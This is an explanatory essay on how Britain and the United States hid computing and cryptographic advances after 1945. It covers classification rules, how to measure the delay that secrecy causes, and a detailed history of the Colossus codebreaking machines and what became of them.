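# Destroyed and classified computing and cryptography after 1945, and what the record implies for secrecy in AI

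## What can a state do to hide a technical advance, and how can the effect be judged?

During and after the Second World War, Britain and the United States made several advances in computing and cryptography that they did not share. They took machines apart, locked reports away, and in some cases tried to stop people outside government from publishing similar work. Much of this came to light only decades later. It is hard to judge whether the rest of the world gets a hidden advance later, never gets it, or gets it at about the same time under somebody else's name. The same question now applies to AI, since the companies that build the most capable systems keep some of what they learn to themselves.

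### Ciphers, keys and classification

A cipher is a method of scrambling messages, and a key is the setting needed to scramble or unscramble one. In a very simple cipher, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. Cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, means working out the message or the key without being given the key. A codebreaker can break this simple cipher by trying all 25 shifts, so serious ciphers have far more keys than anyone could try.

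Governments have reason to keep both codebreaking and cipher design secret. A government that has broken an enemy's cipher loses the advantage once the enemy finds out and changes it, and a government that has designed a strong cipher would rather not share the design. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis, a cryptographer at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency), contrasted cryptography with ordinary science. Most scientists want to publish first because their work gains its value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it. Professional cryptographers therefore work in closed communities, with enough colleagues to maintain quality but no outsiders. The American counterpart of GCHQ is the National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952.

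Governments close off such a community legally through classification, which restricts information to people they have cleared to see it. American presidents have rewritten the classification rules several times since 1945. A fairly full example, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), set three levels according to the harm a leak might do: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The information also had to fall within a listed category, and the list includes cryptology. Officials were to leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt, and they were not to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security". These two safeguards do little for cryptography, because a theorem about numbers may also provide a way to read private messages.

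More important for the history of secret science, the order also required that the US government own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. Under those terms, officials could not classify the work of a university mathematician who reached the same idea without government money or access to secret files. A state would need some other means to keep that mathematician silent.

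### Four acts and four effects

A state can hide an advance by destroying machines, by destroying documents, by classifying ideas, or by restraining outsiders who reach the ideas themselves.

When a state destroys a machine, as Britain did with Colossus codebreaking machines at the end of the war, it removes working proof that such a machine is possible, and new operators can no longer learn on it. The builders are still alive, though, and the drawings may survive. If the state destroys the documents instead, the machine may run for years, but once its builders retire, nobody can check how or why it works. A state that destroys both and swears the builders to silence leaves others very little to start from.

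When a state classifies an idea instead of destroying it, cleared people can go on using and improving it, and the government can release it at any time. Restraining outsiders is different because they have no duty to keep the state's secrets. One American method is the secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the content of a patent application. Another is prepublication review, in which researchers show their work to a government agency before publishing it, either voluntarily or because a rule requires it.

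The effect on outsiders can also take four forms, and a single case may show several of them. The simplest is delay, where outsiders get the advance later than they otherwise would have. Loss is more drastic, because some or all of the knowledge disappears for everyone, including the state that hid it.

Secrecy can misplace credit when outsiders make the same advance independently and people assume they were first. The standard example is public-key cryptography, in which the key that encrypts a message can be public while the key that decrypts it stays private. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know that GCHQ staff had developed such methods before them, and GCHQ did not officially disclose this until 1997. Secrecy can also lead people to give a hidden machine too much credit. In *Colossus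 and Programmability*, Haigh and Priestley (2018) attribute the common description of Colossus as a programmable computer partly to the long secrecy about what it could do. In their view it was neither programmable nor a computer, although a 2015 British postage stamp calls it the world's first electronic digital computer.

Diversion happens when people leave a secret project and use the skills and confidence they gained there in other work. An engineer who has watched a large electronic machine run reliably for a year knows that it can be done, and can argue for building another without explaining where the certainty comes from. The world therefore gets part of the project's benefit indirectly. Historians have trouble documenting this because the people who carried the knowledge had promised not to say where they got it.

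### Lag and delay

The simplest measurement is the lag, the time between a secret discovery and the same discovery in open research:

lag = open date − secret date

In a hypothetical case, an agency finds a way to break a class of ciphers in 1960, and a university group unaware of the agency's work publishes the same method in 1972. The lag is 12 years.

It is tempting to conclude that secrecy cost the world 12 years. That does not follow. The delay that secrecy caused is a different subtraction:

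delay = open date − date at which outsiders would have had the advance without secrecy

No archive records the last of those dates, so it has to be argued for, and the answer depends on what would have happened without secrecy. The lag is 12 years in each of the following cases, but the delay differs. If the agency would have published in 1960 and outsiders would have used the method at once, the delay is the full 12 years. If the method needed computers that no university owned before 1970, outsiders could have read about it in 1960 but used it only from 1970, so secrecy delayed its use by two years. If the agency would never have paid for the research had it been obliged to publish the results, there would have been nothing to publish in 1960, the university group would still have found the method in 1972, and the delay is zero.

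Lag can also understate the effect of secrecy, because it measures the wait for one idea and leaves out whatever people would have built on it. The boldest claims about secrecy are usually about those later inventions. Haigh and Priestley quote Jack Copeland, a writer on the history of computing, who has argued that if Britain had kept the Colossus machines at the heart of a research facility, the Internet and the personal computer might have arrived "a decade or more earlier". Subtracting known dates could not confirm or refute that claim, because it depends on guesses about who would have used the machines, for what, and how quickly others would have copied them.

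Even when the dates are known, the length of the lag depends on which one is taken as the end of secrecy. Ellis says that his internal report showing public-key cryptography to be possible dates from January 1970, and that the first open paper on the subject appeared in 1976, about six years later. The lag is 27 years if measured to GCHQ's official disclosure in 1997, and 46 if measured to the release of Ellis's original papers, which Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, announced to a mailing list in March 2016. The later dates bear on who gets the credit, but the earliest open date, by whatever route the advance got out, is the sensible one for judging what the rest of the world had and when.

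### The secrets nobody can count

Historians can study only the secrets that somebody later released or rediscovered. This selection problem is worse when they try to calculate the lag between a secret discovery and its open rediscovery, because the date of the secret discovery has to come from the agency or a former employee.

The rules give American agencies a good deal of room to keep records secret. Under the Obama administration's order, historically valuable records became public automatically after 25 years, but an agency could exempt information whose release would impair American cryptologic systems or activities. Such records could stay closed for 50 years, and longer in extraordinary cases. If a record's existence was itself classified, the agency could refuse to confirm or deny it. Records that archivists judged to have no permanent historical value could remain classified until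 their scheduled destruction, so some secrets are destroyed without ever having been public. In Britain, according to Ellis, officials by custom normally allow disclosure only after a clear demonstration that continued secrecy has no further benefit.

The released cases are therefore those no longer worth keeping secret, which probably biases the record towards short lags. If the agency in the invented example had found a second method in 1960 that no outsider has yet found, its lag would now exceed 60 years and still be growing, but it would be missing from the record.

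There is also a bias in the other direction, because an agency has some reason to publicise the occasions when it came first and little reason to publicise those when outsiders did. Ellis does acknowledge that the closed community had not anticipated the public-key scheme that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman presented in 1977, which was based on a mathematical puzzle called the "knapsack problem" (he adds that schemes of this kind turned out to be weak). A fair account of how far secret research ran ahead would need all such cases. Probably nobody outside the agencies could compile them, so an average lag calculated from the famous examples would be weak evidence.

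### Rediscovery and skill

The effect of secrecy depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to make the same discovery. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the classic argument that they usually will. He called a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple", and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He considered discoveries that seem to have been made only once to be the exceptions that need explaining. One of his examples is close to a state secret. The English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that were still unknown after his death, and other scientists then made them again.

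Merton put a limit on this argument two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Without that limit, classification would mostly change who gets the credit and do little lasting harm to the world's stock of ideas. Discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. Nobody knows how many are enough, because people who tried and failed seldom appear in the historical record. Merton warned that with fewer people at work, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was writing about funding bodies that wanted to avoid paying for the same research twice, but the point also applies to an agency that hires many of the ablest people in a small field and forbids them to publish. Merton also noticed that a published discovery often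 goes unread until someone makes it again. Each independent version therefore improves the odds that science takes the discovery up, but only if that version is made public.

Merton worked from 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that displace an older one, meaning that later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the sources it built on. Their index is D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ), where Nᵢ counts later papers that cite only the new paper, Nⱼ those that cite both it and its sources, and Nₖ those that cite only the sources. They took 12,564 much-cited papers with D above 0.2 and treated those that displaced the same source as multiple discoveries. They found that breakthroughs did come in multiples, as Merton had said, but his mathematical model fit the data poorly. He had used a Poisson distribution,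 which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The data had a long tail, in which a few ideas had far more discoverers than the model predicts.

This supports Merton only loosely, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result, and scientists who publish openly may influence one another, which secrecy prevents. The long tail also suggests that the chance of rediscovery varies widely between ideas. Neither Merton nor Li and colleagues estimate how long rediscovery takes, which is the most important number for judging delay.

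In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as skills, which people have not written down and perhaps could not. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives an example. Iranian engineers had plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, yet many of their machines destroyed themselves because technicians had assembled them with bare hands. A trace of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor that turns 60,000 times a minute.

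Knowledge of this sort can die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and making it again would partly mean reinventing it. So a state that scraps its machines and disperses the staff may lose something even if every report survives. How much it loses is an open question in each case. The Iranians learned about the gloves by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

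The main historical cases, with their approximate dates, are these:

| Case | What the state did | Secret date | Open date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus (Britain) | Destroyed machines and documents; classified the rest | 1943–45 | 1970s |
| NSA computers (United States) | Classified machines and their uses | 1950s onward | Varies by machine |
| Public-key cryptography (Britain) | Classified the idea | 1970–74 | 1976–77 by rediscovery; 1997 by official disclosure |
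| Differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaking method (United States) | Kept the method secret | 1974 | 1990 |
| Secrecy orders and publication controls (United States) | Restrained outsiders | 1951 onward | No single date |

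## What was Colossus, and what was destroyed after the war?

Colossus was a family of ten electronic machines that Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, used in 1944 and 1945 against a German teleprinter cipher. The machines did one laborious part of the codebreaking, finding the starting positions of certain wheels in the German cipher machine, though people often describe Colossus as reading the messages itself. Britain dismantled eight of the ten after the war, and how much it lost by doing so depends largely on whether they could have done anything else.

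### The Tunny cipher

The German army encrypted its highest-level radio messages with a teleprinter attachment from the Lorenz company, rather than with the better-known Enigma machine. The British called the Lorenz cipher Tunny. A teleprinter represents each character as five bits, which appear on paper tape as holes or gaps. The attachment added a second stream of characters, the key, to the message bit by bit. Two equal bits add to 0, and two different bits add to 1. Adding the same key again restores the original, so a receiving machine with the same settings automatically turned the message back into German.

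Twelve wheels produced the key. Each had a ring of pins, and the operator could set each pin to 0 or 1. Five wheels, which Bletchley Park called the chi wheels, had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions and all moved one place at every character. Another five, which it called the psi wheels, moved together but only at some characters. The remaining two, the motor wheels, controlled when the psi wheels moved. The machine added one bit from a chi wheel and one from a psi wheel to each of the five bits in a character.

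To read a message, the codebreakers needed the pattern of pins on each wheel and each wheel's starting position. The Germans used one set of patterns for many messages, although from August 1944 they changed the patterns daily. The starting positions were different for every message. The chi wheels alone had 41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23, or about 22 million, possible combinations of starting positions.

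Copeland's *Colossus* describes how the British worked out this design without seeing the machine. On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice, with the same wheel settings but slightly different wording. John Tiltman, an army codebreaker, took ten days to separate the two texts, which gave Bletchley Park a long stretch of key. The mathematician Bill Tutte deduced from that key how the wheels moved. Operators sent the wheels' starting positions unencrypted until the autumn of 1942. After that, Bletchley Park needed a way to find the positions from the message alone.

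### Tutte's statistical method

In November 1942, Tutte found a method that exploited the pauses in the movement of the psi wheels. While the wheels stood still, they added the same character repeatedly, so a codebreaker could partly remove their effect by looking only at the changes from one character to the next.

Write Δ for such a change: it is 0 if a bit equals the one before it and 1 if it differs. Let C be the encrypted message, P the German text, and χ and ψ the contributions of the two sets of wheels, and let the numbers 1 and 2 mark the first two of the five bits. Then

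Δ(C₁ + C₂) = Δ(P₁ + P₂) + Δ(χ₁ + χ₂) + Δ(ψ₁ + ψ₂)

According to Copeland, the psi term is 0 about 70 per cent of the time. The term for the German text is 0 about 60 per cent of the time, partly because operators tended to repeat certain characters. These two terms cancel when both are 0 or both are 1, which leaves the message equal to the chi term with probability

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

With the wrong starting positions for the first two chi wheels, the two sides agree about half the time. A message of 5,000 characters gives about 2,500 agreements for a wrong setting and about 2,700 for the right one. Chance typically shifts the count by about 35 either way, so 2,700 should stand out even among more than a thousand wrong settings. The right setting is harder to distinguish with a shorter message.

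The method shrinks the search by splitting it up. The first two wheels have 41 × 31 = 1,271 joint starting positions, and a codebreaker can test all of them while ignoring the other three wheels. Similar tests can then find the other wheels one at a time, in 29 + 26 + 23 = 78 further trials if every test gives a clear answer. Each trial requires only counting, but testing all 1,271 positions on a 5,000-character message takes more than six million comparisons, far too many to make by hand for every message.

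### From two tapes to one

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician at Bletchley Park, proposed doing the counting by machine. The first version began work in June 1943, and its operators called it Heath Robinson after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. Later machines of this type were called Robinsons. A Robinson read two loops of paper tape side by side, one with the message and one with the bits from the wheels. Operators made the loops to lengths with no common factor, so the wheel tape was at a new position each time the message came round.

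The idea worked, but the tapes stretched, tore and fell out of sync. Operators also had to glue each loop to exactly the right length and often got it wrong.

Tommy Flowers, who ran the telephone-switching group at the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill in London, removed the need for a second tape. Colossus generated the wheel patterns in rings of electronic valves (vacuum tubes) and read only the message from tape. The first machine had about 1,600 valves. It reached Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944 and did its first job on 5 February. The later machines, the Mark 2, had about 2,400 valves.

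Priestley and Haigh (2019), in *Colossus*, reconstruct how the machine carried out a run. To find the first two chi wheels, it worked like this:

1. The operator mounts the loop of message tape on a frame of pulleys, sets the known wheel patterns with pins, plugs in the starting positions, and chooses the test with switches.
2. As each character passes the reader, the simulated wheels move on one place. Logic circuits check whether the change in the message matches the change in the wheels, and if so a counter goes up by one.
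3. At the end of the message, the machine compares the count with a threshold that the operator has chosen. If the count is higher, an electric typewriter prints it along with the wheel positions.
4. The counter returns to zero, one wheel's starting position moves on by one place, and the tape comes round again. When that wheel has been through all its positions, the other moves on by one.
5. A lamp lights when both wheels are back where they began.

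The tape ran at 5,000 characters a second, so a 5,000-character message took one second per pass, and the 1,271 passes took about 21 minutes. Mark 2 could test five positions of one wheel in each pass. Priestley and Haigh point out that it therefore needed nine passes to cover the 41-position wheel for each of the 31 positions of the other wheel. That makes 279 passes, which took nearly five minutes.

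| Machine | Characters per second | Passes to set two wheels | Running time, 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | 2,000 | 1,271 | about 53 minutes |
| Colossus, first machine | 5,000 | 1,271 | about 21 minutes |
| Colossus, Mark 2 | 5,000 | 279 | about 4.7 minutes |

These times leave out handling, which mattered more than tape speed. In March 1944 Newman reported that the first Colossus was tackling about 15 messages a day, against one for each working Robinson. A year earlier he had expected about 50 for the electronic machine and six to eight for a Robinson, according to archival research in *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020). Both machines fell well short of the forecast, but Colossus's lead was proportionally larger than Newman had predicted. The tape ran only two and a half times faster on Colossus, so most of the fifteenfold advantage must have come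 from elsewhere. Operators no longer had to punch wheel tapes, recopy messages to new lengths or keep two loops in step.

Colossus produced only counts and wheel positions. Another machine removed the effect of the chi wheels from the message, a separate section usually worked out the psi and motor wheels by hand, and a replica of the German machine printed the text. In December 1944 somebody found a way to decode with Colossus itself, as a check on the settings, but it took an operator an hour and a half to get 41 characters.

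The papers that Haigh and Priestley found suggest that Bletchley Park supported Flowers's work on Colossus, whereas Copeland describes an engineer working on his own initiative while Bletchley Park doubted him. On 1 March 1943 Newman called Flowers's first proposal "basically the right sort of approach" and was glad that Dollis Hill would develop both machines at once. Haigh and Priestley attribute the success to a partnership between the codebreakers and an established engineering organisation. Colossus was unusual less for its idea than for working in time, since American teams with similar ambitions did much worse. One spent two years on a machine called Freak, which also read paper tape into electronic counters, and abandoned it because the counters and memory never worked reliably. Another machine, Amber, stored its data on microfilm and arrived after the Allied victory. It tested 800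 characters a second instead of the 335,000 its designers had aimed for.

### What Colossus could not do

Colossus did no arithmetic beyond counting, but it could count many different things. Its users counted letters to check their results, and they later learned to use it to find the pin patterns as well as the starting positions. Priestley and Haigh found a way to make it multiply by counting. With five 1s on one simulated wheel and seven on another, Colossus would run the wheels through all their joint positions and count 35 times when both gave a 1. The method needs a tape of exactly 1,271 characters and cannot handle a number larger than the wheel that holds it, so it is of no use for real calculation. Jack Good, one of the codebreakers, remembered that a colleague had almost got Colossus to multiply ordinary decimal numbers, but Priestley and Haigh could not work out how.

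The more important limit was that users could not fundamentally change Colossus's program, the sequence of operations it carried out. They could change the test, the wheel patterns, the threshold and the choice of wheels to step, but the order of reading, testing, counting, printing and stepping was built into the hardware. A count could determine whether the typewriter printed, but it could not affect the next test, so the machine could not use one result to work out another. Haigh and Priestley compare Colossus to a washing machine, whose owner can choose a cycle but cannot write a new one.

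Copeland stresses instead that Flowers built in more flexibility than the first job needed, which let the codebreakers apply new methods as they discovered them, and he classes Colossus as a "program-controlled" computer. The disagreement is partly about words, since everybody agrees that users rewired the tests and that the machine stored no program in memory. But under any definition, the simulated wheels had the lengths of the Lorenz wheels, and changing those lengths meant changing the hardware. Against any other cipher, an unmodified Colossus was roughly equivalent to a Robinson without its tape of wheel patterns.

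### What happened to the machines

Ten Colossi were in service when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and an eleventh was almost ready. Bletchley Park went on decoding old Tunny messages until 8 July, but planning for the disposal of the machines had already begun. Haigh and Priestley trace that planning through memos in the British National Archives.

On 3 June 1945 Newman sent a memo headed "Disposal of Machinery" to Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park. He wrote that there would be "no further use for Colossi" once the Tunny work ended, apart from some specimens for further investigation. He proposed keeping two complete machines and saving the tape readers and counters from the others, possibly for the computing research groups that the National Physical Laboratory and others were planning. He argued that the counters would fetch little as scrap but were very valuable intact. The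 remaining racks, including the simulated wheels, were to go back to Dollis Hill to be dismantled. Travis accepted the plan, and a memo of 9 July deals with carrying it out.

Newman expected the older Robinsons to stay useful for research on new problems and perhaps for "low grade work". Travis kept the four newest, with their tape-making equipment and the group that worked on them. The Robinsons were worth keeping because they could compare any two streams of bits punched on tape, whereas a Colossus generated one of its two streams with circuits built to imitate one German machine. The Americans made the same judgement when they turned down the offer of a Colossus and asked for a Robinson. British intelligence later built four new Robinsons, using circuits of the Colossus type.

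The codebreakers kept twice as many Robinsons as Colossi. They had every reason to keep a powerful general-purpose machine, and nobody outside would have known, so their choice is fairly strong evidence that they didn't think they were giving one up. It is weaker evidence about what others might have done with the parts, which is a question for the history of the later computers.

The two surviving Colossi moved with the newly renamed GCHQ to Eastcote, in suburban London, in 1946 and to Cheltenham in the 1950s. A classified GCHQ history from 1973 says that staff tried several times over the years to adapt them to "more general tasks", with varying success. Haigh and Priestley suspect that engineers replaced the simulated wheels with magnetic drum memories.

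The last Colossus probably stopped running in about 1960. Copeland says that GCHQ dismantled one in 1959 and that the other is believed to have stopped running in 1960. Haigh and Priestley cite research by the historian Simon Lavington that puts the end at about 1961. Crypto Museum's *Colossus* includes photographs, which GCHQ released in January 2024, of a Colossus standing at GCHQ in 1963 with a console and a tape reader that may be postwar additions. The photographs can't prove that the machine still ran, but GCHQ had evidently not dismantled both by 1960.

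### The burned drawings and the Churchill story

Flowers later said he had obeyed an order to destroy the records of Colossus. He put the drawings, plans and all other papers about it in a boiler fire and watched them burn. He called the order a terrible mistake.

The date when the drawings were burned is uncertain. Popular accounts place the fire just after the war, together with the dismantling of the machines. But *Turing, Churchill, and the Colossus*, by Bruderer, quotes Tony Sale, the engineer who led the rebuilding of a Colossus, as writing that "in 1960 all the drawings of Colossus were burnt". Sale did not say in that passage who burned them. One reason to favor the later date is that GCHQ was running and altering two Colossi until about then and would have wanted the drawings. But GCHQ may have had its own set, in which case there could have been a fire at Dollis Hill in the 1940s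 and another burning in 1960. Newman's memo does not help date the burning, since it deals with machinery.

The fire destroyed mainly the engineering record. The codebreakers' own account survived. Three of them wrote a report of about 500 pages on the attack on Tunny in 1945, and the government kept it secret.

Many accounts say that Winston Churchill ordered the destruction. Copeland states this as fact but cites no document. He also prints a 2005 letter from Jack Good, but it is hearsay written down sixty years later. Good says only that he had "heard" of a request from Churchill to destroy all the machines and that GCHQ decided to keep at least one. Bruderer calls the story evidently false because two Colossi survived. Their survival does not rule out an order, since the codebreakers could have quietly failed to carry it out in full, which is roughly what Good had heard.

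The memos are better evidence against an order from Churchill. In them, Newman proposes the disposal for technical reasons and Travis agrees, and nothing that Haigh and Priestley quote from them refers to the prime minister. Churchill stayed in office until 26 July 1945, so the dates do not rule out an order, perhaps a spoken one. But the disposal makes sense without one, and there is no good reason to believe he gave one unless a document turns up.

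Most of the machines' valuable parts were not smashed, contrary to the other popular story, in which workers broke the machines up, in some versions into pieces no bigger than a man's hand. Two machines survived whole, and the tape readers and counters of the other eight were set aside, as Newman had asked. Copeland, who deplores the destruction, also reports that racks of Colossus components went to Newman's computing laboratory in Manchester. The story is closer to the truth for the simulated wheels, which held most of the valves in the first Colossus and from which an engineer could have learned the most about which cipher the machine attacked.

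### The bombes

Britain's other famous codebreaking machines, the bombes, searched for the daily settings of Enigma. They were mainly electromechanical, with rotating drums and relays. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman conceived the British design, building on Polish ideas, and the British Tabulating Machine Company made more than 200 of them. In the United States, the office-machine company NCR delivered 121 bombes from mid-1943, each with hundreds of valves.

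The fate of the bombes is less well documented than that of Colossus. The usual account is that Britain broke up most of its bombes and took some to Eastcote, but neither Copeland nor Haigh and Priestley cite a disposal plan like Newman's. At least one of the American machines survives, in the National Cryptologic Museum. The bombes were probably a smaller loss as working technology than Colossus, because they were even more closely tied to one cipher machine than a Robinson was.

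### The reasons for secrecy

At the end of the war, officials told Flowers that Colossus would stay secret indefinitely, and the Official Secrets Act bound everyone who had worked on it. Neither Copeland nor Haigh and Priestley quote a document from 1945 that explains why, so the reasons have to be inferred from later instructions and from what GCHQ did with its machines.

The best-documented reason is that officials wanted to protect the codebreaking methods. When Flowers sought permission to publish, the authorities told him he could describe the hardware, but not "the functions which they performed" or "the weaknesses which led to our successes". Copeland found these instructions, dated 1976 and 1981, in Flowers's files. Hiding the methods made sense, because a country that learned how the irregular movement of the psi wheels had exposed Tunny could look for the same fault in its own machines.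 The instructions date from more than thirty years after the war, so they are better evidence of what officials were protecting by then than of what they had in mind in 1945. But large-scale electronics can hardly have been the main secret for long, because the Americans publicised ENIAC, a large electronic computer, soon after the war.

A second reason is that GCHQ wanted to go on using the machines against other states' ciphers. The documents support this in general terms, but they don't identify a country or a cipher. Newman wrote in his memo that he expected the Robinsons to work on new problems, and the GCHQ history records attempts to adapt the Colossi. Good also wrote that he had used a retained Colossus for a job that the NSA was planning to build a special machine to do, and that the NSA then dropped its plan. Copeland raises, only as a possibility, a more specific theory that Britain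 passed captured Tunny machines to other governments or to companies and then read their messages. He offers no document showing that this happened.

GCHQ also had its own messages to protect, and after Bletchley Park broke the German cipher machines, it was reluctant to trust its most important diplomatic traffic to similar ones. It turned to the one-time pad, in which sender and receiver share a random key that they use for only one message. According to Copeland, former Colossus engineers built a generator of random characters, code-named Donald Duck, and the Colossi checked its tapes for any departure from randomness. The Colossi were well suited to this because it was a counting task. This work gave GCHQ a motive for keeping quiet about the machines, but nobody has produced a document in which an official gives it as the reason.

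If the secrecy was meant to keep the Soviet Union from learning that Britain had broken Tunny, it had failed before the war ended. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, had passed decoded Tunny messages to Moscow. The messages showed that Britain could read the cipher, though not how.

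## Did hiding Colossus delay the modern computer?

The boldest claim about the secrecy around Colossus is that it held back computing as a whole. Jack Copeland makes this claim in a biography of Turing, and Haigh and Priestley quote it in order to reject it. Copeland says that Britain had the most sophisticated electronic machines in Europe at the end of the war and smashed them. If it had not, he argues, Turing, Newman and Flowers would "quickly have adapted" them to scientific work, and there would have been "eight massive electronic computers in the public arena from mid-1945". He suggests on this basis that the internet and the personal computer might have come a decade or more sooner. His reasoning seems to be that more scientists would have used electronic machines early on, so each later invention would have come a little sooner, and these gains would have added up.

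This is right only if the machines were adaptable, secrecy rather than something else held the three men back, and nobody else supplied much the same thing soon afterwards.

Haigh and Priestley argue that Colossus offered little to adapt. It was tied to one German cipher and could only count, whereas scientists in 1945 wanted machines that could multiply. Newman, who was about to start his own computing group, valued the Colossi mainly for their parts. Flowers wanted to build telephone exchanges that switched calls electronically, and Haigh and Priestley dispute the picture of him as a frustrated computer pioneer. In a 1977 talk he said that if he had produced the first electronic digital computer, it was "an accident incidental to the solution of a problem".

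The people who used Colossus were less categorical. *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980) draws on interviews with them from the mid-1970s, when they had no access to their old files. Donald Michie, one of the codebreakers, said that using the machine for unrelated work would have been possible but "strained and artificial". He also thought it was not very far behind ENIAC, its American contemporary, on the way to a general-purpose computer. GCHQ had mixed success in adapting its two remaining Colossi. This is an imperfect test of Copeland's idea, because GCHQ was not looking for a scientific computer, but it does count against the word "quickly".

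### What the Americans made public

ENIAC is the natural comparison because its builders made it public almost at once. The Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia began building it for the US Army in May 1943, mainly to calculate the paths of shells. It had about 18,000 valves, compared with 2,400 in the later Colossi. It could add, multiply, divide and take square roots, and its next step could depend on a result. The announcement in February 1946 made the front page of the *New York Times*. If Britain had unveiled the Colossi in mid-1945, they would have been the only large electronic machines publicly known for about eight months.

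The design for ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, had more influence on later computers. ENIAC's users gave it a new job by moving cables and setting switches, which could take a day or so, and it could store only twenty ten-digit numbers. In his "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", dated 30 June 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked with the ENIAC group, described a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same changeable memory as its data. The machine fetches and carries out the instructions one after another, and users can give it a new job by loading new instructions, without rewiring it. A program can also alter its own instructions as it runs, although von Neumann's draft allowed it to change only the memory address in an instruction. People still argue about how much of this design came from von Neumann and how much from ENIAC's engineers, J. Presper Eckert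 and John Mauchly.

In the summer of 1946 the Moore School taught the EDVAC plans in a lecture course. Some British scientists already knew about the plans. John Womersley, head of the new mathematics division at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), had visited the ENIAC project early in 1945, and the physicist Douglas Hartree had been there by that autumn. So several people who would promote or build Britain's first computers knew of the American work before the public did.

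### Newman at Manchester

Newman became professor of mathematics at Manchester in the autumn of 1945, partly to build a computer. Anderson (2007), in *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?*, quotes a 1946 letter from Newman to von Neumann. Newman wrote that he had decided about eighteen months earlier, before he knew anything of the American work, to try to start a "machine unit". The Colossi were already running when he made that decision. He called himself "a complete beginner, though I have had certain relevant experience", said he was still "a bit cramped in discussing the past", and asked von Neumann "not to put 2 and 2 together too accurately".

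He was similarly guarded when he applied to the Royal Society for money. He mentioned wartime experience, contacts at Dollis Hill, and some fast counters on loan from "a Government Department", but did not say what the counters had counted. In July 1946 the society awarded him £20,000 for construction and £3,000 a year for five years.

Anderson argues that officials knowingly let Newman pass on general knowledge about electronics as long as he kept quiet about codebreaking. The main evidence is that Willis Jackson, then Manchester's professor of electrical engineering, went to Bletchley Park in the summer of 1945 to choose Colossus parts. Jack Good also remembered that Hartree, who sat on the committee that judged Newman's application, had gone to see the machines. Anderson cites no written permission for Newman to share what he had learned, so the claim is an inference, but a reasonable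 one, because Jackson could hardly have seen the machines without clearance.

Parts of Colossus did go into the Manchester computer. In August 1945 Newman asked for the material of two complete machines, presumably from the eight that GCHQ did not keep, and a few thousand other components. Workers were to make everything unrecognisable except the counter racks and the frames that held the tape. That December a lorry and trailer left Bletchley Park under escort with seven to nine tons of equipment. Some of the racks are visible in early photographs of the Manchester machine, and Freddie Williams, the engineer who led its construction, knew where they had come from. It is unclear how much else the engineers reused. They also had surplus components from the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Britain's wartime radar laboratory, so the Colossus parts were useful but probably not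 essential.

Manchester's main technical advance came from radar. Williams, who moved there from TRE in late 1946, had seen American radar engineers trying to store signals on cathode ray tubes, the kind of tube used in old televisions. An electron beam leaves a pattern of charge on the screen, but the charge soon leaks away. Williams and his colleague Tom Kilburn built a circuit that read each spot and rewrote it before it faded. They could store a single bit by the end of 1946 and 2,048 bits by the autumn of 1947. They then tested the tube by building a small computer around it, nicknamed the Baby. The Baby ran its first program in June 1948 and was the first working electronic stored-program computer.

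Participants remembered differently where the Manchester computer's logical design came from. Williams said that neither he nor Kilburn had known "the first thing about computers" when they arrived, and that Newman explained the subject in about half an hour. Kilburn thought he had known how to build a computer by early 1947 but had no idea where he had learned how. Anderson found that Good had drawn a block diagram of a possible machine, which Newman passed to Kilburn in June 1947. Kilburn's report that December cites unpublished work by von Neumann and Turing.

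Neither version traces the design to Colossus. Randell says Newman taught the engineers the principles of von Neumann's computer. Newman had also sent David Rees, a colleague from Bletchley Park, to the Moore School lectures. Although Newman knew Colossus thoroughly, he originally planned to copy one of the machines already under construction elsewhere.

### Turing and the ACE

Turing brought more theory with him than anyone else. In 1936 he had described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation, given the right instructions as input. At Bletchley Park he learned what electronics could do, although Randell found that he had no direct part in designing Colossus. He joined NPL after the war and by the end of 1945 had written a detailed proposal for a stored-program computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). The proposal cited von Neumann's draft but went considerably further.

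Mike Woodger, who worked with Turing at NPL, remembered that Turing had sketched several versions of his design before arriving there. Turing drew on the electronics he knew from Bletchley Park, but he had not yet settled what the memory would be. "That was the big gap," Woodger said. So even Turing, who knew about Colossus and had thought about universal machines for nine years, did not get a design for the memory from it.

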